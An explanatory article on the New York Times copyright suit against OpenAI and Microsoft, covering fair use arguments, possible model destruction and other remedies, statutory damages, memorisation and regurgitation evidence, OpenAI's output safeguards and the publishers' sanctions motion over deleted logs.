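# What the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft could mean for AI developers and their training data

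## The lawsuit and the questions before the court

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* is a copyright lawsuit in the federal district court in Manhattan. The New York Times filed it on 27 December 2023 against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which had by then invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI. The newspaper alleges that the two companies copied millions of its articles, without permission or payment, to build and run large language models (programs that generate text by predicting the next word). It is seeking damages, an injunction and the destruction of models built on its work. The defendants mainly argue fair use, the US rule that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. Developers train nearly all such models on text gathered from the web, much of it copyrighted, so a decision about OpenAI's methods would bear on theirs too.

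### The parties

Four other publishers have brought similar suits. Two sued both companies in 2024: the Daily News group, made up of eight regional newspapers including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, the non-profit that publishes Mother Jones. The Intercept, an online news site, also sued in 2024, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, sued OpenAI in April 2025. Lawyers on both sides call these four and the Times the "news plaintiffs". Lawyers from three firms signed a May 2025 letter to the court for the news plaintiffs (Lieberman, Crosby and Topic, 2025): Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck; Susman Godfrey; and Loevy & Loevy.

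The news plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of copying more than 10.8 million articles, by OpenAI's count. About six million of these "asserted works" are Times articles published from 1928 to 2024, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.

In April 2025 a federal panel sent a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI to a single judge, Sidney Stein. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, had begun one of them, a suit over books, in September 2023 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The authors' case and the news cases raise the same central legal question, but the parties argue them in separate briefs.

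### Where copying may occur

A developer may copy an article at four points on the way from a publisher's website to a chatbot's answer.

The earliest copying took place during collection, when OpenAI gathered text into large datasets before training its models. In the April 2025 *Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Judge Stein summarised the publishers' allegations and named two sources: WebText, which OpenAI assembled from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Common Crawl, a third party's archive of the web. Storing an article in such a dataset makes a copy, whatever happens to it afterwards.

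The next step is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Software loads the stored articles into memory, converts the words to numbers, gives the model part of a passage and checks its prediction of the next word against the real one. It then adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs, to improve later predictions. OpenAI acknowledges in its main brief in the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that its web data included news articles. The parties disagree about how many. OpenAI contends that the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the asserted works into training, which would leave some 4.5 million with no evidence of copying.

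Retrieval happens much later, when someone asks ChatGPT a question it cannot answer from its training data. Using a feature OpenAI calls Browse, ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT picks the pages that look relevant, requests their text, extracts passages and writes an answer with links to the sources. The publishers call this "grounding" or "retrieval-augmented generation". It makes new copies each time and would do so even if OpenAI had never trained on news articles.

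Finally, pretraining can encode particular passages in a model's weights (memorisation), and the model may then output them word for word or nearly so (regurgitation). OpenAI describes regurgitation as extremely rare. An answer that draws on retrieved pages can also quote or closely paraphrase them.

Each of these raises its own fair use question, because the copies differ in purpose and in how much of them the public sees. Judge Stein can therefore rule differently on each. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, urges roughly that in an outside brief. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A developer facing that outcome could keep its trained models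 but would have to license the pages it reproduces or redesign its live answers.

### The four fair use factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Copying for a new purpose or with a new character, known as transformative use, favours the copier.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Factual writing gets thinner protection than fiction.
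3. The amount taken, in relation to the whole work.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh these factors together, without a formula. On the purpose factor, OpenAI argues that journalists write to engage readers, whereas pretraining extracts patterns of language and facts about the world from a very large body of text. It defends Browse separately, as a research tool that finds facts and restates them. The publishers reply that the products do the job of a newspaper. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that the advantage of chatbots is that they are "actually designed to answer your question" rather than return a list of links, according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026).

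The nature of the works probably helps OpenAI, at least for the most factual ones. Its lawyers point to a page of sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. A long investigative article contains far more protected expression than either, so this factor may not favor OpenAI equally across 10.8 million articles.

The defendants copied whole articles, so the amount taken appears at first to weigh against them. OpenAI relies on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 decision usually known as *Google Books*. In that case, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that Google could scan entire books to build a search index because it showed users only snippets. The court focused on how much of the text reached the public. OpenAI says its models likewise do not display the articles.

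*Google Books* is also OpenAI's main authority on market harm. The Second Circuit reasoned that copyright generally does not protect against sales lost because a snippet supplied a bare fact. The comparison is strong for pretraining but weaker for retrieval, because Google's snippets helped readers find books, while the publishers allege that a chatbot's answer removes the need to visit their sites.

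### Two California rulings on books

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on similar questions in the same week of June 2025. Both cases were about training models on authors' books, not about retrieval.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup issued a split decision on 23 June that distinguished how Anthropic obtained books from how it used them to train its Claude models. He held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so" (quoted in Ohio State University Libraries, *Fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update*, 2026). He refused Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated books in its collection, and the company then settled for $1.5 billion.

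In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided on 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. He saw "no serious question" that the purpose of the use favoured Meta. But he decided the case on the evidence before him, which he considered thin, and he disagreed with Alsup's reasoning on market harm.

Alsup and Chhabria disagree about market dilution, the theory that large amounts of AI-written text can harm the market for original works without copying them. Alsup rejected the theory, writing that the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that schools teach children to write well and so produce a wave of competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a language model can produce far more competing works than any class of pupils could. He thought dilution could defeat a fair use defence, but the authors in his case lost because they had not proved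 it. He added that markets for news may be more vulnerable to this kind of competition than others, and the news plaintiffs now cite him on that point.

In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, its running account of the case, OpenAI writes that two judges found training to be "highly transformative and protected by fair use". That is a fair description of the outcomes on training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but it leaves out the pirated copies in *Bartz* and the missing evidence in *Kadrey*, both of which a publisher with stronger evidence would use.

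Neither ruling binds Judge Stein. Both came from trial courts in California, which is in a different appellate circuit, and other judges may find trial court decisions persuasive but need not follow them. He must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, so *Google Books*, a Second Circuit decision, carries more weight with him. No appeals court has reviewed either ruling. The settlement ended *Bartz*, and Copyhype (2026) reported in July that Judge Chhabria had refused to allow an early appeal in *Kadrey* on the question of pirated downloads.

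### What Judge Stein decided in April 2025

Judge Stein has not yet ruled on fair use. His opinion of 4 April 2025 ruled on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a legal claim. The opinion covered the suits by the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting.

The core claim, that the defendants directly infringed copyright, went forward. OpenAI had challenged only part of it, arguing that the publishers had waited too long to sue over copying in 2019 and 2020, but Stein disagreed. He also let the Daily News group's trademark claims proceed, although the publishers have since dropped them. He permanently dismissed the unfair competition claims, in which the publishers alleged that the defendants took "hot news" and the Times's product recommendations.

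Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over ChatGPT's abridgements of its articles because the abridgements shared only facts and ideas with the originals, and copyright protects neither. The dismissal may matter more than it seemed to at the time, because OpenAI now relies on that holding to defend both pretraining and Browse. The holding does not settle whether either is lawful, since producing a lawful summary can still depend on making an unlawful copy.

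The copyright-notice claim is that OpenAI stripped bylines and copyright notices from articles, in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Part of this claim survived, and both OpenAI and the publishers have since asked for rulings on it. The contributory claim was that the companies were liable for infringement by their users. It survived in 2025 but ended in August 2026, after the Supreme Court narrowed such liability in *Cox v. Sony*, according to *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

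### The motions of 4 September 2026

On 4 September 2026 all sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are not in genuine dispute.

OpenAI wants Judge Stein to declare that pretraining and Browse are both fair use. If Browse is not fair use, OpenAI argues that publishers who knew how to block its browsing agent and did not do so gave it an implied licence. It does not seek a general ruling on outputs, and it argues that a claim that any particular answer copies an article would need a separate analysis.

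Microsoft asked for judgment on every claim the Times and the Daily News group brought against it. Its lawyers called the training of a large language model "new and different and far beyond any previously existing use or market", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

The news plaintiffs asked the judge to reject the fair use defence and to find the defendants liable for copying at five stages. PPC Land lists these as acquisition, training, grounding, outputs and a fifth that is redacted in the public version of the brief. The plaintiffs also want statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, to be awarded per article rather than per newspaper issue.

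In their motion, the publishers press the grounding and output claims against Microsoft only, because they want the court to decide first whether to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting evidence and misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. On the motions as filed, the court could therefore rule for OpenAI on retrieval this round but could not find it liable on that issue. The Times and the Daily News group also ask for judgment only on articles that closely match the defendants' copies. To qualify, 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The rest would go to a jury, so even a broad win for the publishers would not end the case.

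The day before, the US Department of Justice had filed a statement supporting the fair use defence. In October the publishers answered the defendants with a 76-page brief, arguing that neither training nor retrieval is fair use and that no implied licence exists, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On 6 November Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including publishers' associations, libraries, investors and law professors.

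### Which models are at issue, and where the case stands

Judge Stein limited the claims in the authors' suit to older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and struck out references to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and their successors, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors' download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*.

The news cases appear to cover much the same range of models, though that limit comes from several orders rather than one. Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025), issued that December, put on hold Ziff Davis's claims about nine models, including o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because they were not already part of the combined litigation. A discovery order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* also defines "the models at issue" by reference to a filing in the authors' case. Ziff Davis's claims about the newer models were not dismissed, so it could return to them later. For now, a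 ruling would apply to those models only by analogy, and OpenAI would have to consider whether it had built them in the same way.

As of 5 December 2026, no decision, settlement or hearing date has been publicly reported in the news cases. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked to argue their motions in person. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), published in late November, reports that the written arguments in the parallel suit over books are complete and that the court will schedule a hearing before it decides.

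## The request to destroy models, and what a court could order instead

In its 2023 complaint, the Times asked for the destruction of every GPT or other large language model, and every training set, that contains its articles. Its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), proposed on 25 June, repeats the request word for word. In August, Judge Stein rejected the part of that amendment about Microsoft's alleged contribution to OpenAI's copying, according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). Because that part didn't concern remedies, the ruling gave the Times no reason to drop its request for destruction.

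### What section 503(b) allows

The request relies on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets a court order, as part of a final judgment, the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the plates, masters and other articles that could be used to make more. A law professor writing in The Conversation in January 2024 gave the example of pirated vinyl, where a judge can have both the counterfeit records and the master disks that stamped them destroyed. Training sets easily qualify as copies, since they hold the text of the articles. A model qualifies as a copy only if its weights count as one, but it might qualify as an article used to make copies if it can reproduce the newspaper's articles on request.

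A court can order the destruction of models only as part of a final judgment, so the September motions cannot lead directly to such an order. The publishers would first have to win on liability and then argue separately about the remedy.

Even then, the judge could refuse. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction, asking whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer more hardship, and what the public interest favours. The article in The Conversation describes a stricter test, under which destruction must not prevent lawful activities and must be the only remedy that could stop the infringement. Neither condition appears in the text of section 503(b), and Wilf-Townsend thinks a court might sometimes prefer deletion because it is easier to administer than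 the alternatives. The difference probably matters little here, because ChatGPT has many lawful uses and OpenAI could retrain its models or restrict their output, which would count against destruction on either test. The Conversation article called a destruction order "extremely unlikely".

### Whether destruction would be proportionate

US regulators have already made companies delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered this in 2019 for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, and later for the photo app Everalbum. Its orders covered anything derived "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. He thinks it was reasonable for specialised models that owed most of their value to that data, but the same rule could require a large language model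 to be deleted because of a single unlawfully used blog post. He found no court decision on model deletion.

He proposes instead that the judge begin with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful material. For the news cases, the volume of text gives a first approximation. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the 10.8 million asserted works average 750 words each, an assumption made only for illustration, they would come to about 10.8 billion tokens, or less than 0.1 per cent of that total.

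That figure probably understates the publishers' case. Well-edited news may improve a model more than an equal amount of ordinary web text, and the Times alleges that the defendants curated the training material to feature its work disproportionately. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that deletion might be justified if OpenAI's models infringed copyright in huge portions of their training data, and he suggests that a court could consider the combined interests of everyone affected, including other rightsholders.

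He also thinks the judge should consider what the developer knew. When a landowner unknowingly builds a little way over a boundary, courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money, but they are much less lenient when the trespass was deliberate. OpenAI cannot easily claim it did not know about the copying, since it acknowledges that its web data included news articles. But it can argue that it believed the copying was lawful, and the two California rulings make that belief look more reasonable.

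Samuelson (2024) raises a different objection in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*. A training set and a model are separate, so a developer might infringe by assembling the training set even if the model does not infringe. When she wrote, courts had refused to extend liability from an infringing preparatory step to a later product that did not itself infringe. The Times could partly avoid this objection by relying on the second category in section 503(b), but only for models that can still reproduce its articles.

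Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, is more sympathetic to the newspaper. She treats the suit as a claim that OpenAI enriched itself unjustly, and she thinks strong remedies may be needed to deter deliberate free-riding. But she concludes that complete destruction would usually "exceed the taint". She would require a causal link between the infringed material and whatever the court erases, and would not allow erasure as punishment. She also points out that offers to license the articles weaken any claim of irreparable harm, because they put a price on the loss.

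Roberts suggests partial destruction "to the extent feasible". A developer can partially destroy a dataset by deleting files. Partially destroying a model is harder because, as she recognises, training mixes an article's influence with that of everything else in the weights. The developer would have to retrain the model or use a technique to remove what it learned from the articles, and neither resembles destroying part of a stock of records.

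Roberts and Wilf-Townsend disagree most sharply about bargaining. Wilf-Townsend worries that any plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a developer's most valuable asset and demand a payment unrelated to the harm. Roberts sees a benefit in that pressure because it may reopen negotiations or force a licence. Both could be right, depending on the strength of the claim. A developer therefore has reason to take the request seriously in settlement talks even if a judge is unlikely to grant it.

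### Whether model weights are a copy

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. If a model's weights meet that definition for a memorised article, a company may infringe again whenever it copies the model to another server. If they do not, the copying ended with training, and damages look like a more natural remedy than destroying the model.

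The publishers take the first view. The Times alleges that the models "themselves have memorized" its works, and the New York Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes models that "embody unauthorized copies" of the newspapers' articles. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its May 2025 report on AI training, saying that the answer depends on whether a model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question.

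Two European courts reached different results a week apart in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the High Court in London considered Getty's argument that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored or reproduced the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

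The Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI on 11 November. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The judges found that simple prompts made ChatGPT output recognisable lyrics, and concluded that the models contained the lyrics even though they held the words as numerical values. They also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copying for analysis but not memorisation. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

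The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Getty did not contend that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs, whereas GEMA had outputs that matched its lyrics. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model. Neither decision binds Judge Stein, but the Munich case is closer to his because it involved text and two of the same models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Even so, its reasoning would help the publishers only with articles they can show a model memorised. Proof that a model contains a few hundred articles would not establish that it contains six million, and the judge would again have to consider whether destroying the whole model was proportionate.

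### Two American outcomes

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Anthropic using their lyrics to train future Claude models. Judge Eumi Lee refused on 25 March 2025, even though the publishers had not asked Anthropic to retrain or withdraw any existing model. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* gives two main reasons. First, the publishers had not specified how many songs the order would cover or how Anthropic could tell whether it was complying. Second, they had not shown irreparable harm. The reputational harm they described came largely from Claude's outputs, which the two sides had already dealt with by agreement, and they had not shown that money could not compensate them for any lost licence fees.

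The first problem should be easier for the news plaintiffs, who have listed the works they are suing over. The second may be harder. Although they would be seeking a permanent order after winning on liability, with a much fuller record than the music publishers had, they would still need to explain why money is inadequate. Evidence of harm from outputs might justify limits on outputs but not the destruction of a model.

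The other outcome is the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Bruni's *Training on Trial* counts it among the largest in US copyright litigation. The terms require Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from those files, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. They do not require it to destroy a model. The parties negotiated these terms after the judge had found training itself to be fair use, so the settlement is weak evidence of what a court would order if training were unlawful. It does show that authors with a strong claim about how their books were acquired accepted money and the deletion of source files.

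### What destroying the older models would change

The models at issue run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. Destroying them would stop OpenAI and Microsoft from offering them, and any customer whose software still depended on one would have to switch. Both companies are defendants, so a court could order each to destroy the copies it holds. Samuelson and Wilf-Townsend both note that if a developer had published its model's weights, a court could order it to delete its own copies but could not recover those that other people had downloaded.

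An order against the older models would not automatically apply to current ones. Ziff Davis's claims about newer models are on hold, and section 503(b) covers only things connected to a proven infringement. The Times's request is broad enough to include newer models, but the newspaper would need findings about how OpenAI trained them and what they contain. Deleting older models also would not remove anything that newer ones had already gained from them. Wilf-Townsend points out that a company can use an existing model to help train the next, such as by generating training examples.

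The balance of hardships depends partly on the age of the models. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week, which would weigh heavily against shutting down its current products but matters much less for a model few people still use. Destroying a model therefore becomes easier to justify as it ages, but also achieves less. Destroying the training sets might have more practical effect, since OpenAI could otherwise use them again.

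### Retraining, unlearning and other orders

Retraining is the most thorough alternative. The developer would remove the works at issue from its data and pretrain the model again from scratch. It would also have to find copies on other websites and in third-party archives, or the new model would still be trained on some of the text. Wilf-Townsend puts the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That expense makes sense only for a model the company intends to keep selling. If a court ordered OpenAI to retrain GPT-3, the company would presumably retire the model instead.

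Unlearning would be cheaper than repeating the whole of training, because engineers adjust the weights of a finished model to remove particular material. In principle, this comes closest to the partial destruction Roberts has in mind. But in the 2024 research that Wilf-Townsend cites, these methods removed information imperfectly and made models worse at other tasks. A judge considering unlearning now would need newer evidence, including a test of whether the articles had been removed from the model.

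A court could limit the model's output by ordering filters that block copied passages, or further training that makes the model less likely to produce them. Both would leave the training data and most or all of the model in place. These measures address the harm readers and publishers can see, but a determined user may still get round them, so Wilf-Townsend expects judges to need standards that tolerate imperfect compliance. A filter also does not address the main complaint of a plaintiff who believes the weights themselves are an unlawful copy.

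A continuing royalty would let the developer keep the model and pay for its use. In Wilf-Townsend's version, the developer would owe a fee each time an output came close enough to a protected work. The developer could then choose how to reduce copying, and the court would not have to supervise its engineering. Someone would still have to decide how similar an output must be to trigger the fee, and count the outputs that qualify. Samuelson objects that no existing body can license every work in a training set. That is a serious problem for an industry-wide scheme, but less so here, because a court could set a royalty for a limited group of named publishers. Existing news licences might help it choose a rate.

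Damages are the simplest of these remedies to administer, but they mainly compensate for past harm. Wilf-Townsend notes that a company will probably keep using a valuable model if continued use carries no further penalty. Whether there is a further penalty depends partly on the legal status of the weights. On balance, the scholarship and the two American outcomes suggest that some combination of money, deletion of source files and output limits is more likely than the destruction of a model.

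### Damages by the article or by the issue

Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The plaintiff gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. The total therefore depends heavily on whether a "work" is a single article or a whole day's newspaper.

The Times's claims cover 6,030,928 articles. A daily paper would have produced about 35,400 issues between 1928 and 2024. The table multiplies each number by the statutory rates as an illustration, not a forecast of an award.

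| Rate per work | Counted by article | Counted by issue |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $4.5 billion | $27 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $181 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $905 billion | $5.3 billion |

The same question affects the Daily News group. Its eight newspapers list more than 73,000 registered copyrights in their complaint, all for newspaper issues. At the minimum rate, damages for those would come to about $55 million.

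The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when a court counts awards of statutory damages. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed only one award per music album because the owners had issued the songs together. Six years later, in a case against the music service MP3tunes, it allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also sold individually. By analogy, the publishers have a better argument for separate awards for articles they put online one at a time than for those that first appeared only in print. A judge could conceivably count the two groups differently.

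The registration requirement could reduce the totals further. A publisher can claim statutory damages only for works it registered before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. An article that OpenAI copied in 2019 and the publisher registered years later would normally not qualify, though the publisher could still seek its actual losses and the defendants' profits from the copying. The number of eligible works would also fall if the court accepted OpenAI's argument that the evidence does not show that all the asserted works were used in training.

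A court can award separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation for removing copyright notices, even if the work is not registered. The publishers would have to show that the removal helped to cause or conceal infringement, which Samuelson thought would be difficult.

If the case reached the question of statutory damages, either side could insist that a jury choose the amount within the range the law allows. Samuelson doubts that enormous awards would be justified for text that was openly available online, where the actual loss from training may be very small. She also thinks most generative AI companies could not survive such awards, though companies as large as Microsoft might.

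## How often the models repeat articles, and how developers prevent it

The Times attached a hundred examples of copying to its 2023 complaint, in Exhibit J. In each one, GPT-4 reproduced part of a Times article word for word or nearly so. OpenAI responded in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The next month it told the court that the newspaper had manipulated prompts to force these results, which OpenAI still describes as a misuse of its products. In March 2026 it was still trying to establish how the Times had obtained the results, and asked for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

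Both sides could be right about Exhibit J, because a model can memorise an article and still almost never repeat it to an ordinary user. The parties' experts have run separate tests of how much text the model's weights hold and how often that text reaches users.

### Why models memorise some passages

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to better predict the next word in each excerpt. A single copy of an article has little effect among trillions of other words, but a hundred copies push the weights in the same direction a hundred times, until the model predicts each word of the article with near certainty.

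Small increases in the probability of each correct word make the model much more likely to reproduce a passage, because it generates one word at a time and must get every word right. If it gives each correct word a probability of 90 per cent, its chance of producing a particular 50-word passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per word, the chance is about 60 per cent.

In its summary judgment brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) says that a model learns the Gettysburg Address, for example, much as it learns a common idiom, because the speech appears in thousands of texts. OpenAI concedes that pretraining gives a model no way to distinguish such a text from a popular passage that is still in copyright. News is exposed to this problem because other websites syndicate, quote and repost it.

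OpenAI calls the result "highly atypical", but Ziff Davis's complaint, as summarized in Judge Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025), describes it as a normal consequence of training.

### OpenAI's four safeguards

The first safeguard is de-duplication, which removes repeated text before training starts. OpenAI was doing this by 2019, for GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added "fuzzy" matching to find near-copies, and for later models it also looked for phrases that recur across otherwise different documents, such as a quotation that appears in many book reviews. De-duplication addresses the main cause of memorisation, but it can't help with a model that has already been trained.

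OpenAI also avoids training the model on the same excerpt again until it has used the rest of the dataset. It uses two standard techniques to discourage the model from relying on the quirks of particular examples. Drop-out switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

After pretraining, OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text. It says this was enormously successful in internal tests, and that it kept improving the method through 2023 and 2024. A model that refuses to reproduce a passage may still have it stored in its weights.

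The last safeguard checks the model's output as it appears. Comparing every answer with all the training data would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether a phrase is on a list. The list contains the passages that OpenAI's internal tests found its models were most likely to repeat.

Suppose a developer builds such a filter for a list of 1,000 phrases, using a row of 10,000 bits that all start at zero. Seven hash functions (formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random number) each convert a phrase into a position in that row. To add a phrase, the software sets the bits at its seven positions to one. To check a phrase in an answer, it calculates the seven positions again. If any of those bits is still zero, the phrase is not on the list.

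The filter always catches a listed phrase, because the phrase's seven bits were set to one at the start and nothing resets them. It sometimes wrongly flags an unlisted phrase. After the software has added all 1,000 phrases, about 50.3 per cent of the bits are ones, so the chance that an unlisted phrase's seven positions all hold ones is 0.503 to the seventh power, or about 0.8 per cent.

The filter lets most reworded text through for the same reason it lets through most other text that isn't on its list. Changing one word of a phrase maps it to seven new positions, and the filter does not measure how similar two phrases are. A close paraphrase has about a 99.2 per cent chance of getting through, even if a judge might consider it an infringing copy.

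An error rate of 0.8 per cent would also be too high in practice. A 500-word answer contains several hundred overlapping phrases, and the filter would wrongly flag at least one of them in nearly every answer. Tripling the number of bits and hash functions cuts the error rate to less than one in a million and requires a modest amount of extra memory. Choosing what to list is harder, because the filter can't block a memorised article that the developer's tests missed.

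### What the chat logs contain

OpenAI's main evidence that the safeguards work is a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that it gave the plaintiffs. Its expert searched them for the works at issue in the lawsuit and found 24 cases in which ChatGPT repeated them verbatim, a rate of 0.00012 per cent. The publishers' experts ran their own searches and, according to OpenAI, found similar or lower rates.

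| Whose analysis | Rate | Equivalent per billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |

The passages were short. OpenAI says the longest verbatim runs were 29 and 43 words. In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim passages in the same 20 million conversations. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words.

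These figures are good evidence that few people use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles. That helps OpenAI on fair use, because *Google Books* makes the amount of text shown to the public important. The figures are weaker evidence of how the model responds when somebody does want an article, because most of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with news. OpenAI argued that 99.99 per cent of them were irrelevant to the claims, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. If that figure were exact, about 2,000 conversations would be relevant, and 24 cases would be 1.2 per cent of those. The 99.99 per cent was a round number used in legal argument, not a measurement, but the calculation shows that the rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted.

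ChatGPT's logs contain tens of billions of conversations, so even OpenAI's tiny rate would mean about 12,000 cases in every ten billion.

### What forced tests can establish

Experts on both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI's expert first asked the models about 710 randomly chosen works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then used what OpenAI calls adversarial techniques on 19 works, one from each of the plaintiffs' news outlets. More than 9,400 prompts produced an average of 2.3 per cent of the works' text.

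Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used far more prompts, over 250 million, including some on models that OpenAI has not released and on settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot reach. By OpenAI's account, they drew partial text from under 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works. They obtained, also by its account, an average of under 4.4 per cent of each of those works, which would be under 33 words of a 750-word article.

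PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI compares this with *Google Books*, where the authors lost even though their researchers recovered 16 per cent of the text they targeted. The comparison helps OpenAI on the amount of text revealed. But the Second Circuit also relied on how scattered Google's snippets were, and memorised text tends to come out as a continuous run. In the authors' case against OpenAI, an expert who used 5.3 million prompts obtained 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 per cent of the book, but a passage of that length is longer than many newspaper articles.

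Forced tests can prove that a model has memorised a passage even if no user ever asked for it, in which case the logs would not show it. A failed test does not prove that the model hasn't memorised the passage, since a different prompt might have worked, so the 2.6 per cent is a minimum for how much the models have memorised. If the rate were the same across the Times's six million works, that would come to as many as 157,000 works. None of these tests measures how often a reader would come across the text by chance.

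### The sanctions motion

The publishers argue that OpenAI should not be allowed to use the 20 million conversations at all. In a motion dated 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of deleting evidence, distorting the sample and concealing that it could search its own records.

They say OpenAI made tens of billions of consumer conversations unsearchable by compressing them, on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. They also say it destroyed billions more that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with nearly all records from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

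The publishers say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected for the sample. It had deleted more than a million of these, and it replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers' expert concluded that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. OpenAI then used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who oversees the exchange of evidence, said these had made the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before the exchange of evidence closed.

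The accusation about search tools may be the most damaging. OpenAI's lawyers told the court in September 2024 that the company did not have tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 its witness Vincent Monaco declared that it would have to design a custom system to search a large set of conversations. The publishers say OpenAI had already built tools for both jobs under an internal programme called Project Giraffe, and that Monaco admitted this under oath in April 2026. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so the claim is hard for outsiders to assess.

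The publishers want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, said in a statement that OpenAI had "lied" to the court (*New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

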